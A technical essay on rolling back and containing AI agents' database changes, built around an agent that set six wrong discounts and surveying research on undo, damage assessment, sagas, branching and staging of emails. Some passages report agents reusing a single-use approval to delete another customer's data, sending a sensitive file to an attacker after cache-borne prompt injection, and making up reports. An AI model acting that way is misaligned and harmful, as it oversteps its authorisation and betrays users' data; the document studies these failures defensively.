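After an auditor traces the six wrong discounts to an outdated customer file, the company still has to repair the accounts and invoices. It can choose among four operations, all of which people sometimes call "rollback". Restoring a snapshot replaces the current data with an earlier copy. Undoing a transaction restores only the values that the transaction changed. Rewinding and replaying starts from a snapshot and repeats every later operation except the unwanted ones. Compensation leaves the old action in place and adds a new one to offset it.

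The operations need different records, and they leave the company in different positions at noon:

| Operation | Records it needs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restore the 9:59 snapshot | One copy of the data | Removes the 6 errors, but also 335 legitimate changes and 194 correct invoices |
| Undo the agent's transaction | The old value of each field it changed | Removes the 6 errors and 34 correct discounts, and leaves the invoices alone |
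| Rewind, then replay all but the agent's transaction | A snapshot, and every later operation in order, with its values and its source | Gives the same discounts as the undo. If the billing job recalculates its totals, 6 invoices become right and 34 become wrong |
| Compensate | The arguments and result of each action, and another action that offsets it | Adds 6 corrected invoices and 6 emails, and keeps the originals on record |

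Selective undo works best at field level. Before restoring a field's old value, it should check that the field still contains the value the agent wrote. Suppose an agent changed account 17's discount from 5% to 15%, and a manager then changed it to 10%. The field no longer contains the agent's value, so the company should ask the manager before restoring 5%.

For a replay, the company can substitute a corrected transaction that covers only the 34 right accounts. Reenactment can compute hypothetical histories of this kind. The company also has to block the replay's external effects. If the billing job emails each invoice when it creates it, a replay that doesn't block emails would send all 200 again.

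### Which later transactions the error reached

Undoing the discounts doesn't correct the invoices that used them. Researchers who study database attacks call the search for such consequences damage assessment. *Design and Evaluation of A Data Partitioning-Based Intrusion Management Architecture* (Felemban, Javed and colleagues, 2018) defines a malicious transaction as one that writes incorrect data, whether through an attack or a user's mistake, so the term also covers an agent's honest error. A transaction is "affected" if it reads a value that a malicious or affected transaction wrote.

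Let W be the set of items that a transaction writes and R the set it reads. A later transaction *j* depends on an earlier transaction *i* if

(W*ᵢ* − items that other transactions overwrote in between) ∩ R*ⱼ* ≠ ∅.

The subtraction removes values that no longer existed when *j* ran. If someone had reset account 17 to 5% at 10:30, the billing job would have read the reset value, and invoice 17 wouldn't depend on the agent's transaction.

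Damage assessment applies this test again and again, starting from the malicious transaction, until it finds no more affected transactions. Repair then covers the whole set. For the morning's three main transactions, the sets are:

| Transaction | Reads | Writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, 10:00 | 40 account numbers | 40 discounts |
| Clerk, 10:10 | Account number 17 | Phone number of account 17 |
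| Billing job, 11:00 | 200 accounts' numbers and discounts, and their orders | 200 invoices |

Felemban and colleagues use whole records as their items. The agent wrote to record 17 and the clerk's transaction read it, so their test would mark the clerk's correction as affected, and rolling it back would restore the wrong phone number. At field level, the clerk's transaction doesn't depend on the agent's, because it never read the discount.

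The number of invoices the test marks also depends on the size of the transactions. If the billing job wrote all its invoices in one transaction, the test would mark all 200 as affected. With one transaction per invoice, it would mark 40, and the company would again need the discount policy to find the 6 wrong ones.

The test needs a record of what each transaction read, which a write-ahead log doesn't contain. The company would have to get that record from the text of the statements or from provenance. Even then, the test would miss decisions people made after seeing a wrong discount on a screen.

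Damage can also keep spreading while it is being assessed. In a bank example from Felemban and colleagues, a malicious user changes the balances of accounts X and Y, and two other customers withdraw money from them within five seconds. The administrator shuts the database down half a minute after the attack and needs 2 minutes and 20 seconds to repair it. Meanwhile, a fourth customer can't open account Z, which nobody had touched. Felemban and colleagues therefore designed a system that blocks only the data segments the attack affected.

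At noon, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Stop new invoices for the agent's 40 accounts, and let employees keep working on the other 960.
2. Compare the 40 discounts with the policy, and set the 6 wrong ones back to 5% if they still contain the agent's 15%.
3. Look for other programs and agents that read those six discounts after 10:00.
4. Recalculate the six invoices, mark the old versions as replaced, and keep them for the audit.
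5. Write to the six customers.

The clerk's phone number and the 300 other changes stay in place throughout. The last step is partly a business decision, because the customer behind account 17 may already have paid the $850. The company could ask for the other $100 or honour the lower price, and it can't tell from a log which is better.

### ANCORA: removing one web request

Before a company can undo an unwanted action, it has to know which database operations belonged to it. That is difficult for web applications, which keep a pool of open database connections and lend them to one request after another. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ANCORA*, solve this problem for attacks on web applications. Once someone has identified a malicious request, their system finds its database operations in four steps:

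1. Small additions to the web framework put markers with the request's identifier into the log of system calls, the services that programs ask of the operating system. On servers that switch between requests within one thread, they also add a marker at every switch. The markers show which system calls belong to which request.
2. From the malicious request's calls, ANCORA gets the network addresses and ports of its database connection, and the times when the request first and last used it.
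3. MySQL and PostgreSQL normally assign one worker thread or process to each connection. The pool lends a connection to only one request at a time, so everything that worker did between those two times belongs to the malicious request.
4. The worker writes the statements it runs to the database's own log. ANCORA extracts the ones it wrote in that period.

For files, the system follows every process that the request started, directly or through other processes, and lists what they wrote.

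ANCORA then restores the latest database snapshot from before the attack and replays all logged changes except the malicious ones, in their original order. It replaces damaged system files with clean copies. In folders where users store data, it restores the affected files and replays the legitimate writes. For binary files and other complex formats, where leaving out a write could corrupt the file, an administrator can decide what to keep.

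Peng and colleagues tested ANCORA on ten web applications and 20 attacks that exploit published vulnerabilities, with up to 150 simultaneous users. They counted a recovery as accurate only if it kept exactly the right set of operations. ANCORA was 99.9% accurate. At 150 users, it averaged 99.81% for database operations and 100% for files. SANARE, an earlier system that uses machine learning to match requests to operations, averaged 24.18% and 26.08%. They attribute ANCORA's few errors to events that the logging tool dropped under heavy load.

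In a case study, 30 simulated users produced 5,398 database writes and 2,128 file changes in one minute while an attacker altered a page template and installed a hidden program. ANCORA removed only the two malicious database writes and the malicious file. SANARE also removed 13 legitimate writes and missed the file.

In the worst case, ANCORA increased response times by 19.8% and reduced queries per second by 17.8%. For seven of the ten applications, response times rose by less than 5%. Storage may be a bigger obstacle, because ANCORA used an average of 580 KiB per request, or nearly 600 gigabytes for a million requests.

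Recovery took an average of 9.03 seconds for 1,000 database operations and 3.67 seconds for 100 files. The slowest application needed 46.2 seconds for 1,000 operations. Most of the average database recovery time seems to be fixed overhead, probably from restoring the snapshot, since 200 operations already took an average of 7.25 seconds. Each further operation added about 2 milliseconds.

Much of the method would work for agents. ANCORA could separate the agent's requests from the clerk's even though both use the sales application's service account. A harness could mark the start and end of each tool call in the same way. Tracking processes would reveal files that an agent changed through a script.

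The accuracy figure doesn't carry over as easily, because it measures whether ANCORA removed the right operations, not whether the remaining data was correct. ANCORA does no damage assessment, and like reenactment, it would repeat any wrong total the billing job had calculated in its own code. An attacker's request is also usually entirely unwanted, whereas 34 of the agent's 40 changes were right.

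ANCORA can list a request's calls to outside services but can't reverse them, so someone would still have to deal with the six emails. It also doesn't cover caches or message queues, and it can't link a database connection to a worker if there is a proxy between the application and the database.

### Sagas and the limits of compensation

When an action has effects outside the database, the company needs another action to compensate for them. In 1987, the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas, a general method for doing this in long tasks. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a saga as a long transaction divided into smaller ones, each of which commits separately and has a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, the saga cancels the hotel and then the flight, in reverse order,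 because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Others can see the changes made by a saga's steps before the whole task succeeds, unlike those made by an unfinished database transaction. Someone else may have missed the last hotel room because the saga had booked it, and the airline may charge a cancellation fee. Compensation brings the company to an acceptable state, which may differ from the original one.

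*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) grades actions by how well another action can reverse them. A person labels each tool in advance as having an exact inverse, having an inverse that works only under certain conditions, having a compensation with some loss, or being irreversible. The last group includes effects on the outside world. Changing a discount has an exact inverse if someone kept the old value. Replacing an invoice is a compensation with some loss, and an email cannot be reversed. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step, so the morning's work would score zero, even though the company can restore every discount exactly.

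### Who writes the inverse action

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lets agents that repair faults in cloud systems reverse their own work. It allows only actions that have an undo operation. It blocks destructive commands or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

The repairing agent works in batches of up to 20 commands. Before each batch, STRATUS records the state of the system and a severity score, a weighted sum of alerts, broken service agreements and failed machines. If the batch crashes the system or raises the score, an "undo agent" restores the recorded states from a stack, most recent first. The undo agent follows a fixed procedure and doesn't use a language model to choose what to undo. The repairing agent can then try another plan.

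Chen and colleagues prove that, outside a batch, the severity never rises above its starting level. The proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent writes at a time. Neither assumption would hold for the accounts table, where a clerk may edit a record ten minutes after the agent. Chen and colleagues also concede that perfect undo is difficult when an action affects application data or outside services.

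On 13 repair problems, STRATUS with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9 (69.2%). It solved 3 (23.1%) when it could retry but not undo, and 2 (15.4%) when it could not retry. Undo probably helped so much because a failed repair leaves the system harder to fix. The best competing agent solved 46.2%. On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved half, but in eight problems it relied on restarting a component to clear the artificial fault, which might not work with a real fault.

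Perera and colleagues built RAC, a system that allows irreversible actions. It intercepts and logs each tool call. After a failure, it retries the call if the problem seems temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If that fails too, it reverses all the run's completed actions, starting with the latest, and updates the agent's prompt with an account of what happened.

The inverse can come from the developer's settings, from the tool's definition or, if neither provides one, from a language model. The paper gives two different orders for checking the first two sources. In most of the experiments, the model had to find the inverses itself.

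| | STRATUS | RAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who supplies the inverse | The system's developers, through its tools | The application's developer, the tool's developer or a language model |
| When | Before the action | Before the run, or during the rollback if a model has to find it |
| What triggers it | A crash or a higher severity score | An error that retries and alternatives don't solve |
| If an action has no inverse | Refuses the action | Assumes the action had no side effects |
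| If the inverse fails | The guarantee no longer holds | Reports the error to the user |

RAC's assumption about missing inverses is convenient for harmless tools, such as one that prints text, but wrong for an email. RAC would probably find no tool to unsend the message and carry on as if there were nothing to reverse. Perera and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work. In their pseudocode, a failed compensation also ends the rollback, so the effects of earlier actions would apparently remain until the user dealt with them.

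On customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, RAC succeeded in 97%, 100% and 99% of runs. An ordinary agent built in LangGraph, a common framework, succeeded in 82%, 90% and 45%. SagaLLM, which plans the whole task and its compensations in advance, did about as well as RAC. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could test it.

The test closest to a real rollback asked the agent to book one flight for each of three people and made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agent in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all three failed every run. The paper reports that RAC is 1.5 to 8 or more times as efficient in time and tokens on complex problems. On this task, RAC took less than half as long as SagaLLM but used twice as many tokens.

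Neither system would have reacted to the six discounts at 10:00, because the update caused no error or alert. By noon, the company could still use RAC's log as a list of actions to reverse, but RAC reverses everything in a run, so it would also remove the 34 correct discounts.

### When a restored agent repeats itself

Many harnesses let a user return an agent to an earlier checkpoint. This restores the agent's conversation but does not undo its changes to outside systems. An agent restored to 9:58 has no record of the 10:00 update and may repeat it after the company has corrected the discounts.

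*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then contacts a service Bob controls. The service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays Bob a second time.

Banks and other services try to prevent such duplicates by asking for a unique reference with each request. An ordinary program can store the reference and send it again. In this example, the model generates a new reference after the restore, so the bank treats the second transfer as a separate payment. In the ACRFence tests, which used a simulated bank, all 10 restored runs repeated the committed transfer, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The tests used one model and one kind of duplicate check, so other set-ups may produce fewer duplicates. But Zheng and colleagues found reports of similar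 problems in 12 agent frameworks, and they found no framework that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once.

A restore can also bring back a permission the agent has already used. In a second test, a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data reappeared after a restore, and the agent reused it to delete another customer's data. The reuse succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals.

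Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log outside the agent that records its irreversible actions. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent tried to repeat a logged money transfer, it would receive the recorded reply, and no more money would move. A transfer to a different recipient would need explicit permission to start a new line of work. They haven't yet built or tested this part.

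Duplicates can occur without a restore if a service carries out an action but its confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in 12 business tasks. When two small open models simply retried, they duplicated an effect in 53.33% of trials.

The researchers then had the harness calculate a reference from the task and the call's arguments, so that an identical retry carried the same reference. Two commercial models recovered in only 33.20% of the runs they could complete without the fault, because only some of the services checked references. When all the services did, the figure rose to 97.24%, with no duplicates. The method assumes that two identical calls within a task are one action, so it would also block a second payment that the user wanted. It wouldn't catch a retry whose arguments the model had changed.

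Whether a retry works depends heavily on when the fault occurs. With the commercial models, simple retries worked in 78.44% of such runs when the fault came before the service had changed anything, but in only 21.48% when it came after the change. On four tasks with several steps, retries never worked when the fault interrupted the change halfway. Checking the service's state before retrying helped with one of the four.

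RAC's safety mechanism would probably retry a call after a timeout, which would create a duplicate if the first call had succeeded. An audit log should therefore distinguish "failed" from "outcome unknown".

### What a rollback leaves in the agent

A checkpoint may also fail to restore the agent completely. While a model processes text, its server stores intermediate results in a key/value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studies applications that delete a rejected line of work from the transcript but continue with the old cache. The model still uses the deleted text, even though the new request doesn't contain it.

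In their test, an agent had to send a sensitive file to the finance desk, but a document, tool result or message in the rejected work gave an attacker's address instead. Across seven families of open models, the agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases. It did so in none of the 63 when the researchers rebuilt the cache from the cleaned transcript and gave the model the same new text. Replacing only the attacker's details in the cache with neutral words also removed the effect, which is strong evidence that the deleted content caused it.

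Two models sent the file to the attacker in all nine of their cases, and three never did. LangGraph's own rollback function gave no protection. It correctly removed the rejected work from the transcript, but the agent still chose the attacker in 25 of 45 cases. A warning in the prompt to distrust rejected content reduced this to 14 cases.

The problem arises only if the application keeps a session's cache after the rollback. Some servers are safe because they reuse cached results only for text in the new request. Zhang and Yang couldn't determine how commercial model services behave. When the problem does occur, an auditor can't find its cause in the transcript, so the log needs to identify the cache the model used.

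According to Shah and Kathrotia, a complete rollback has to cover the outside environment, the prompt, the session history, the agent's long-term memory and the model server's cache. They recommend that the harness record an identifier for the restored version of each, so that a simple program can check that the identifiers belong together. If the company restored the accounts table but not the agent's memory, a remembered note such as "account 17 gets 15%" could cause the error again in the next run.

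Restoring every part still doesn't help if the agent started from a bad plan or bad information. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35, returning the agents' own state to the point before the first error would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. A language model made these judgements, so the numbers are approximate. Similarly, if the company restored its agent to 9:58 without updating the old customer file, the agent would run the script on that file and select the same six customers again.

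## Containing changes before they are committed

If the agent ran its script on the old customer file again, the company would want to catch the six wrong discounts before the billing job read them. Containment means keeping a change's affected set small and known until a person or an automatic check approves the change.

Access control limits what an agent may touch, but this agent needed permission to change discounts to do its job, and it used the same permission for the 6 wrong accounts as for the 34 right ones. Undo happens only after other people and programs have had a chance to act on a change. With containment, a reviewer can inspect the new discounts while the billing job still reads the old ones.

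### Working on a branch

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated database state that users can change independently of the state it came from. The branch and its source share as much unchanged data as possible, usually through copy-on-write. Creating the branch copies almost no data, and the database stores a separate version of an item only when one side changes it.

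Databases create branches in different ways. Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, marks a position in the write-ahead log and rebuilds the branch's pages from there. Dolt, a database modelled on Git, stores its data in a tree of hashed pieces, so a new branch is only a pointer to one version of the tree. *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small browser database in which a branch is a timestamp. The branch shows the main data as of that moment, plus its own changes.

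Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Git4Data*, add branching commands to MatrixOne, a cloud database. For the accounts table, they would look roughly like this:

```
CREATE SNAPSHOT before_run FOR TABLE accounts;
DATA BRANCH CREATE TABLE accounts_r58
  FROM accounts{snapshot='before_run'};

-- The agent raises 40 discounts in accounts_r58.

CREATE SNAPSHOT after_run FOR TABLE accounts_r58;
DATA BRANCH DIFF accounts_r58{snapshot='after_run'}
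  AGAINST accounts{snapshot='before_run'};

-- A reviewer checks the difference.

DATA BRANCH MERGE accounts_r58{snapshot='after_run'}
  INTO accounts WHEN CONFLICT FAIL;
```

If the reviewer rejects the changes, the company deletes `accounts_r58`, and the live table never contained them.

The commands are fast even on large tables. Branching a 100-gigabyte test table took 0.2 seconds and 314 kilobytes, while a full copy took 115 seconds and 34 gigabytes. After 1,000 records had changed, finding the differences took 0.19 seconds, compared with 316 seconds for an ordinary query over the whole tables.

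The review takes longer, and the delay can cause new errors. If nobody has merged the branch by 11:00, the billing job will use 5% for all 40 accounts. This will correct the 6 wrong invoices, but 34 customers will pay too much. The company would have to finish the review before 11:00 or hold back the invoices for those accounts.

### What the reviewer sees

The usefulness of the review depends on how finely the database reports the difference:

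| Level of the difference | What the reviewer sees |
| --- | --- |
| Table | The accounts table has changed |
| Record | 40 accounts, each with its old and new record |
| Field | 40 discounts, each going from 5% to 15% |

With the table-level difference, the reviewer can only guess. The record-level difference contains all the necessary information, but in a table with 50 fields the reviewer would have to search each pair of records for the changed value. The field-level difference also makes it obvious that the agent changed only discounts.

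None of them marks the six errors, so the reviewer still has to check the accounts against the discount policy. A reviewer who skims 40 nearly identical lines will probably approve them all.

### When the clerk edits account 17 first

Suppose the reviewer approves the branch at 10:30. By then, the clerk has corrected account 17's phone number in the live table, while the branch still has the old number. Replacing the live table with the branch would discard the correction, along with everything else employees had changed since 10:00.

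A three-way merge avoids this by comparing both versions with the one they started from. For most accounts only one side has changed, so the merge keeps that side's version. Account 17 has changed on both sides, and the result depends on the merge's unit:

| How the merge treats account 17 | Discount | Phone number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By record, stop on a conflict | 5% | New |
| By record, keep the live version | 5% | New |
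| By record, keep the branch's version | 15% | Old |
| By field | 15% | New |

Git4Data merges by record and offers the first three options. Stopping cancels the whole merge, so the other 39 discounts stay at 5% too. Keeping the live version gives the right discount here only because account 17 happens to be one of the six errors. If it had been one of the other 34, the customer would have lost a discount because a clerk corrected a phone number. According to Gou and colleagues, tools for data lakes (large collections of files) compare whole tables or files, so even edits to different records can conflict.

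Dolt merges by field, so it reports a conflict only if both sides of a merge set the same field of the same record to different values, according to DoltHub's *Conflicts*. It also tries to merge changes inside a JSON field. In an example from DoltHub's *Cell-level Three-way Merge in Dolt* (2020), two branches change different fields of Vermont's record, and the merged record contains both the new population and the new capital. DoltHub's *Previewing Merge Conflicts* (2025) describes how users can list the conflicts before the merge changes any data.

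Merging by field keeps the clerk's work but also lets the wrong discount through without flagging it. A record-level conflict would have made somebody look at account 17. That isn't a good reason to merge by record, though, because the other five errors would cause no conflict at either level.

A merge without conflicts can still break a rule. Suppose the company allows at most 50 accounts to have a 15% discount, and no account has that discount at 10:00. The agent raises 40 accounts to 15% on its branch while an employee raises 15 others in the live table. Each set of changes stays within the limit, but the merged table has 55 accounts at 15%. Gou and colleagues name this as an open problem. The company would have to check such rules on the merged data before publishing it.

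### Checking whether the agent's decision still holds

An agent may also decide on a change and find that the data has moved on before it can write. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested checks for this on 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or granting a role. They ran the operations on PostgreSQL and changed the data just before each write. These are the results for 1,600 changes that didn't affect whether the operation was safe:

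| What the check compares | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
| --- | --- |
| The state of the whole database | 100% |
| The version number of the record | 80% |
| The values that the decision depends on | 0% |

All three checks stopped every harmful change in the main test. For account 17, the third kind of check could require that the discount still be 5%. The clerk's correction would then not block the commit, but a manager's change of the discount to 10% would.

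The third check can detect only the hazards its conditions cover. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside those conditions, it missed all five. If the customer's contract had ended at 10:20 and was stored in another table, a check on the discount alone would not detect the change.

The harness should also record the version number itself. When the check used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models often wrote a different number from the one they had seen, and sometimes that number happened to match the record's new version. When the check used the number the harness had recorded, there were no unsafe writes.

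### Databases with hundreds of branches

Agents seem to use branches far more than people do. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches than people and performed 50 times more rollbacks. The paper gives no totals, dates or description of the tasks, so these figures are a poor basis for a company's capacity planning.

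BranchBench tests whether databases can handle workloads that repeatedly create and change branches. In each step, a worker creates a branch, changes its data or structure, runs queries to judge the result, and may then delete the branch. The five workloads imitate software development, reproducing a failure, cleaning data, searching a tree of possible plans, and simulating many possible futures. The smallest has one worker taking 10 steps, and the simulation has 1,000 workers that create one branch each. Each system had two hours per workload.

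| System | Workloads completed | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolt | 3 of 5 | Reads slowed down as branches and changes accumulated |
| PostgreSQL, copying files | 2 of 5 | Nobody can be connected to the source during the copy |
| PostgreSQL, transactions and savepoints | 2 of 5 | Switching to another branch discards the current one |
| Neon | 1 of 5 | The service allowed only 20 live branches |
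| TigerData | 1 of 5 | Slow branch creation and limits on requests |
| Xata | 0 of 5 | The company disabled the researchers' access |

Some of these obstacles are limits of a hosted service, not of the branching method. For example, Neon finished 33 of 1,000 steps in the tree search, mainly because it reached its branch limit. But the two systems also showed a trade-off between branching speed and read speed. Dolt was 25 times faster than Neon at creating branches and 1,500 times faster at switching between them, but its reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower.

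The results are weak evidence against using branches for review, because the discount agent needs only one branch of a small table. BranchBench also doesn't test the situation with the clerk, because Ang and colleagues assumed that nobody else was using the database, and their steps don't include merges.

Dolt kept the history of rejected branches after they were deleted, which took up 63.6 megabytes in the failure workload, while Neon freed the space. That history matters to an auditor because it may be the only record of what an agent tried and abandoned.

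Git4Data has since improved on part of this result. It finished the simulation with 1,000 agents in 400 seconds, while Dolt failed to finish within two hours on the same server. On the other four workloads, it was 8.4 to 18.5 times as fast as Dolt. However, Gou and colleagues ran those four with 5 agents and 20 steps each, far fewer than the 10 workers and 100 steps each in the original tree search, so the test doesn't establish that Git4Data could complete all five workloads at full size.

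A database branch also doesn't cover the agent's files or running programs. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang and colleagues describe an agent that branches a database but keeps the same Python session, which still holds the old table structure. Branching only the session would let its trial changes reach the shared database. They are building a tool that branches both. In early tests, it saved a gigabyte of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for a standard container tool. Outside services such as a bank or a mail server usually can't be branched at all.

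### Rules inside the query

Some errors are predictable enough that a company can write a rule against them and let the database do the checking. Summers proposes Data Flow Control, in which a rule states which records a result may or must come from. Access control can let an agent read receipts and write expenses, but it doesn't stop the agent from writing an expense for which no receipt exists. A Data Flow Control rule can:

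```
SOURCE REQUIRED Receipts SINK Expenses
CONSTRAINT Receipts.id = Expenses.id
ON FAIL KILL
```

The source is where the data must come from, and the sink is the table the rule protects. Every new or updated expense must derive from a receipt with the same identifier. If one doesn't, KILL cancels the whole query. The alternative, REMOVE, would leave out only that expense.

| What the agent does | Result |
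| --- | --- |
| Copies receipt 3 with a query that reads the receipts table | Allowed |
| Writes an invented car purchase as fixed values | Cancelled, because no receipt contributed |
| Reads receipt 3 but files the expense as number 4 | Cancelled, because the identifiers differ |
| Copies receipt 3 but multiplies the cost by ten | Allowed, because the rule compares only identifiers |
| Reads receipt 3 into its prompt, then writes the correct values itself | Cancelled, because the database sees only fixed values |

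The company could prevent the inflated cost by also requiring the two costs to match. The last case restricts how agents can work. The expense is correct, but it passed through the model, where the database can't trace it. The agent would have to write a query that copies the receipt directly.

Summers's software, Passant, avoids computing provenance polynomials by rewriting the query so that the database checks the rule while it calculates the result. For the expenses, it adds a comparison of the two identifiers to the query.

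On average this added almost nothing to the running time in five database engines: DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server. Summers used standard analytical queries and a simple rule that every result satisfied, which should be the slowest case because the rule never reduces the amount of data. One query was a clear exception because it only checked whether a matching record existed, and Passant had to turn that check into a full join.

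Passant's method covers only monotonic queries, in which adding input records never removes a result. A query for accounts not on a payment-hold list isn't monotonic, because adding an account to the list removes it from the result. Passant also checks one query at a time. Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries a department's total travel costs, then the same total without one employee. Each answer satisfies a rule against revealing individual expenses, but subtracting the second from the first reveals that employee's costs.

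For the discounts, the company could keep a table of eligible customers and require every change to derive from it. If that table were correct, the rule would stop the six errors. If somebody had filled it from the old customer file, the rule would allow all 40 changes. Because the sink is a whole table, the rule would also block the clerk's correction, which doesn't derive from the eligibility table. To avoid that, the company would have to move discounts into their own table.

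### Holding emails and payments

Neither a branch nor a rule can recall an email, but a harness can hold outgoing actions until the rest of the task has passed its checks. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, divide an agent's actions into three classes:

| Class | Example | What Atomix does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible | Reserving a hotel room | Carries it out immediately and cancels it if the task fails |
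| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Applies it only when the task succeeds |
| Irreversible | Sending an email or a payment | Holds it and tells the agent that it is queued |

One test used 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or the agent's information was out of date. Atomix sent none of them. A system that relied on compensation sent 400, and one that restored checkpoints and retried sent 200. In a comparison test with 500 valid emails, all the systems delivered every email.

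The protection depends on developers classifying each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. Atomix also can't release several emails as a unit. If the first goes out and the second keeps failing, the task is left half-finished. An agent that needs a payment's confirmation number for its next step can't continue while the payment is on hold.

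Some harmful actions look fine until someone considers where their content came from. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a team's chat. Each step is normal, but together they may leak the key. Cordon keeps file changes in a separate copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, records which results each change or message used, and checks everything together before releasing it. It stopped the violation in all 45 test tasks, while checks based on existing tools stopped it in 14. The researchers chose tasks with the kind of violation Cordon was built to catch, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Their speed measurements leave out the time spent waiting for people to approve actions.

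Neither system would have stopped the six wrong emails if applied only to the agent, because the billing job sent them an hour later, using data that the agent had changed. The company would have to stage the billing job's emails too, and add a condition for the gate to hold them, since no step had failed. Atomix lets a company add its own check, which could compare each invoice's discount with the policy. Holding all invoices until the afternoon would also have worked that day, because somebody found the error at noon.

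### Errors noticed after the merge

If the reviewer rejects the agent's branch, the company doesn't need fine-grained tracking to drop it, because nothing outside the branch depends on the fields that changed. This may happen often, since the Neon figures suggest that agents discard a lot of their work.

But suppose the reviewer finds all 40 discounts plausible and merges them at 10:30. At 11:00 the billing job writes the same six wrong invoices, and at noon the company has the same problem it would have had without a branch. Deleting the branch no longer helps. To correct only the errors, the company again needs the old value of each field.

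The branch can supply those values if the company keeps it. The diff the reviewer saw contains all 40 old discounts, and a merge log can record who approved the merge and when. But merging in Zeta-Lite retires the branch, and Gou and colleagues warn that permanent snapshots make storage grow because the database can't clean up old data that the snapshots refer to. Saving only the 40 pairs of old and new values with the approval would take very little space.

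The company could not identify the six invoices even from a complete copy of the branch, because the billing job read the discounts from the live table after the merge. The company still needs provenance for the invoices or a record of what the job read.

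## How fine should tracking be? Arguments and costs

Provenance for the invoices is available at noon only if the company recorded it earlier or kept the data needed to rebuild it. Since nobody knows in advance which changes will be wrong, a company might decide to record the full lineage of everything its agents do. The argument for this policy has four premises:

1. People often find an error only after others have used the wrong data.
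2. Only lineage can identify those uses.
3. Lineage that nobody recorded at the time is lost.
4. The cost of recording it is bearable.

### How long errors stay hidden

Some errors stay hidden for a long time, though the evidence comes from very few systems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs, with about 40 scheduled jobs. In each incident, something was wrong for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automatic indicator looked normal. People looking at the system's output caught about 70% of the failures, while its 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks kept passing during most of them. One job sent out leftover headings as if they were a weekly review, and the result looked plausible for weeks.

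The 60-day figure is for a failing backup and appears to include weeks in which Wu was already testing explanations. Wu also left out failures that were immediately obvious, so the study can't show what share of errors stays hidden. Many of the incidents involved jobs that never ran or reports that a model made up, not wrong values in a shared database. The study is therefore better evidence that people notice errors late than that others build on them in the meantime. In the accounts example, the billing job used the wrong discounts within an hour.

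The true share of silent errors is probably well above what public incident reports show, because nobody can report an error they haven't noticed. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) sorts 137 incidents in which AI systems did real damage, and counts 65 deletions but only 23 "silent" failures, such as invented records or undone human work. Halamish and Tokarev work for a data-security vendor, and their totals don't add up neatly, but underreporting is the larger problem. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a study of the services that run language models, makes the same point about issue trackers, where loud failures get attention within minutes and silent ones rarely appear.

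### Finding the uses without lineage

The company could also find the six wrong invoices without fine-grained lineage. It could take the accounts as they stood at 11:00, correct the six discounts, recalculate all 200 invoices and compare the totals. Exactly six would differ. The company would need to know only that the billing job reads the accounts table, which is table-level lineage.

Recalculation gets slower as the data grows, and it doesn't work for decisions that nobody can rerun, such as the employee's refusal of a better price. In that case, a record of who read account 17 may be the auditor's only lead.

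Some lineage can be recovered even if nobody recorded it. For changes made in SQL, an auditor can use reenactment to compute the lineage months later, if the company kept the statements and the old versions of the rows. Model decisions are harder to reconstruct, because reruns may give different answers and attribution methods often pick the wrong source. So when an agent acts, the company has to save the prompt, the approvals and the files that scripts read. It can wait to link them until somebody needs the links.

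However, the saved material must still exist when somebody finds the error. Databricks, for example, keeps old table versions for seven days by default, and some of Wu's incidents lasted longer than that. A company that plans to recompute lineage has to keep old versions for longer than its errors usually stay hidden, and it can only guess how long that is.

### Storage for one morning and for a million runs

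Text records take up little space. Suppose each log entry takes 512 bytes, a figure Shah and Kathrotia use in their estimates, and each account's record takes 1,000 bytes. Between 10:00 and noon, the agent, the clerk and the other employees made 341 changes to accounts. If each employee's change was its own transaction, there were 302 transactions.

| Level | What the company stores | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
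| Table | 302 entries and a copy of the table from 9:59 | 1.15 MB |
| Record, key only | 341 entries | 175 KB |
| Record, with values | 341 entries, each with the whole record before and after | 857 KB |
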